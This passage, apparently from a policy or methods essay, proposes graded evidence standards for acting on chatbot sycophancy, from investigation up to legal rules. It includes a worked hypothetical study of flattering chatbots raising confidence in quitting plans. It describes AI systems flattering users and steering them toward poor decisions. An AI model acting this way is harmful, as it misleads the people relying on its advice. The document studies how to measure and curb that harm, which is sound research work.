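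A company should randomly assign users to the current model or the retrained one and compare how good their decisions are. This tests both whether retraining helps and whether the current model does harm. If people make better decisions with the retrained model, something about the current one was making their decisions worse, and the company can act without first settling what counts as sycophancy. Orben and Matias also want researchers to test remedies while still gathering evidence of harm. If the trial finds no difference, the company needs to check whether retraining changed the model's behaviour.

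About half of the users in such a trial should have a sound plan or a fair grievance. Otherwise the trial can't detect people being talked out of good decisions.

### A graded standard

The standard below draws on all three approaches. It is a proposal, and its numbers are judgements that others could reasonably change.

| Decision | Sample precision | Comparison | Outcome | Replication and independence |
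|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Any size, with the confidence interval | Any | Any plausible sign of harm, including transcripts and case reports | None |
| Run a reversible training trial | Interval excludes zero | Ordinary or neutral chatbot | A decision, task or later report, beyond ratings given straight after the chat | One repeat, which the company may run itself |
| Change the default model | 80% power for the smallest effect worth the cost | Retrained and current model | Behaviour or well-being weeks later, and harm from overcorrection | Two preregistered trials, one by an outside team |
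| Impose a lasting rule | Even the low end of the combined interval justifies the cost | Products with and without the required change | The harm the rule names, in the people it covers | Similar results on several models, from two teams that the industry does not fund |

It takes little evidence to justify an investigation, because a false alarm does little harm and small studies are good at showing how things go wrong. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) goes further and argues that studies of how AI helps people with laboratory work should aim for rich description instead of statistical power, since nobody is using them for a "go/no-go" decision. That makes sense for an early study, but the reasoning doesn't apply to replacing a default model, which is a go/no-go decision.

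A reversible trial gives the retrained model to a limited number of consenting users for a fixed period, with the old version ready to restore. GRADE has a similar category for treatments that doctors should use only in research.

Changing the default calls for an outside team because analysts make different choices even with the same data. The 2026 guidelines for AI trials cite a large project in which 74% of reanalyses reached the original conclusion, but only 34% came close to the original estimate. An outside team is also needed because a company has a stake in the answer. If the company refuses outsiders the access they need, Orben and Matias's rule should apply, and less evidence should be enough to change the default.

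Companies regularly change their default models without trials like these. Requiring two trials to remove flattery and none to add it would protect whatever flattery a model already has. Any change meant to make a model more agreeable should therefore meet the same standard. If a company has no good trial of either kind of change, it should follow its written rules for the model's behaviour, as OpenAI eventually did with GPT-4o.

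The last row of the table is for substantive rules. Duties to test and report need much less evidence, for the reasons Casper and colleagues give. Light remedies, such as SB 243's crisis protocol, also need much less evidence when the harm is severe. Lawmakers who rely on such an exception should say so in writing and set a date to check the results. This would prevent some of what happened in the Irish guidelines.

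How much precision to require should also depend on who is at risk. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues warn that rejecting every low-powered study would discourage research on people who are hard to recruit. Researchers may never find 1,570 people with a history of psychosis who are willing and able to take part safely. Several teams could pool smaller samples, and journals should let them publish modest conclusions.

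### The standard applied to a 40-person study

In a hypothetical preregistered study, 40 adults who are thinking of leaving their jobs discuss the plan for 20 minutes, half with a flattering chatbot and half with a critical one. Afterwards, the flattered group is more confident in the plan by d = 0.70 (p = 0.03).

The 95% interval around the estimate of 0.70 runs from about 0.06 to 1.34. With 20 people per group, an estimate had to be at least 0.64 to be significant. If the true effect were 0.2, significant estimates from such a study would average about 0.8, so an estimate of 0.70 is not evidence of a large effect. If the prior odds that the harm is real are 1 to 3 and power is just under 10%, the chance that it is real given this result is about 39%.

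*GRADE Guidance 34* advises lowering the certainty rating when a confidence interval clearly crosses the threshold for a decision. This study's interval does so if the company would act on an effect of 0.2 or more. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks from AI, recommends stating what a small human study can and cannot detect. The paper should therefore state that the study had 80% power only for effects of about 0.9 or more.

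The 2026 guidelines include a template for claims that do not overreach. For this study, the claim would be roughly that, among 40 adults considering leaving their jobs, a flattering chatbot raised confidence in the plan by 0.70 standard deviations (0.06 to 1.34) compared with a critical one, measured right after a single conversation. A headline such as "AI flattery leads people to quit their jobs" would overreach, because the study did not measure resignations or compare the flattering chatbot with an ordinary one.

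The study is more than enough reason to investigate. Somebody at the company should read all 40 conversations, then send the participants' opening messages to the company's own product. If the product tells people to resign before they have found other work or checked their savings, the company should fix it at once, because that is clearly bad advice even without a user study.

The study does not justify a training trial, because it used a critical chatbot for comparison and measured only confidence. The company could repeat it with its current product and a neutral version, using 400 people per group, and ask participants a month later what they had done about their jobs. If the neutral group had prepared better by d = 0.15, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.01 to 0.29. That would justify a reversible trial but not a new default.

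If the smallest effect that would justify a new default is 0.1 standard deviations, each of the two trials comparing the retrained and current models needs about 1,570 people per group. Both trials should include people with good reasons to leave, so that the researchers can count anyone the new model talks out of leaving. The 40-person study might support a legal duty to test for this kind of advice, but it is far too weak to support a legal limit on how much models agree with users.

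### Keeping the evidence usable

Registered Reports are the best format for the larger trials because they let reviewers object to a poor comparison while the researchers can still change it.

Researchers should also share the conversations, since readers need them to judge what the chatbot did. Some will be too private to post, but outside researchers could read those under a confidentiality agreement. The chatbot's instructions and the analysis code can nearly always be public. The 2026 guidelines recommend making stronger claims only as a study passes more of four checks, which are disclosing the methods, sharing the materials, having somebody independent check them, and having others repeat the work. Nobody has yet tested whether following all 33 guidelines produces better research, as the paper acknowledges.

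Every paper should record the exact model version, the system prompt, the settings and the dates of the conversations. The name "ChatGPT" is not enough, because the model behind it changes. Companies could help by keeping the versions used in important trials available to researchers after withdrawing them from the public.

Before deciding whether a new model needs another trial with thousands of people, the company can run cheaper tests of what the model writes, such as measuring the share of its arguments that support the user's leaning. That share was 62% for Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot. If an update raises the share from 62% to 63%, their results are probably still a reasonable guide. If it raises the share to 85%, which is higher than anything they tested, the company should test the model on people before release.
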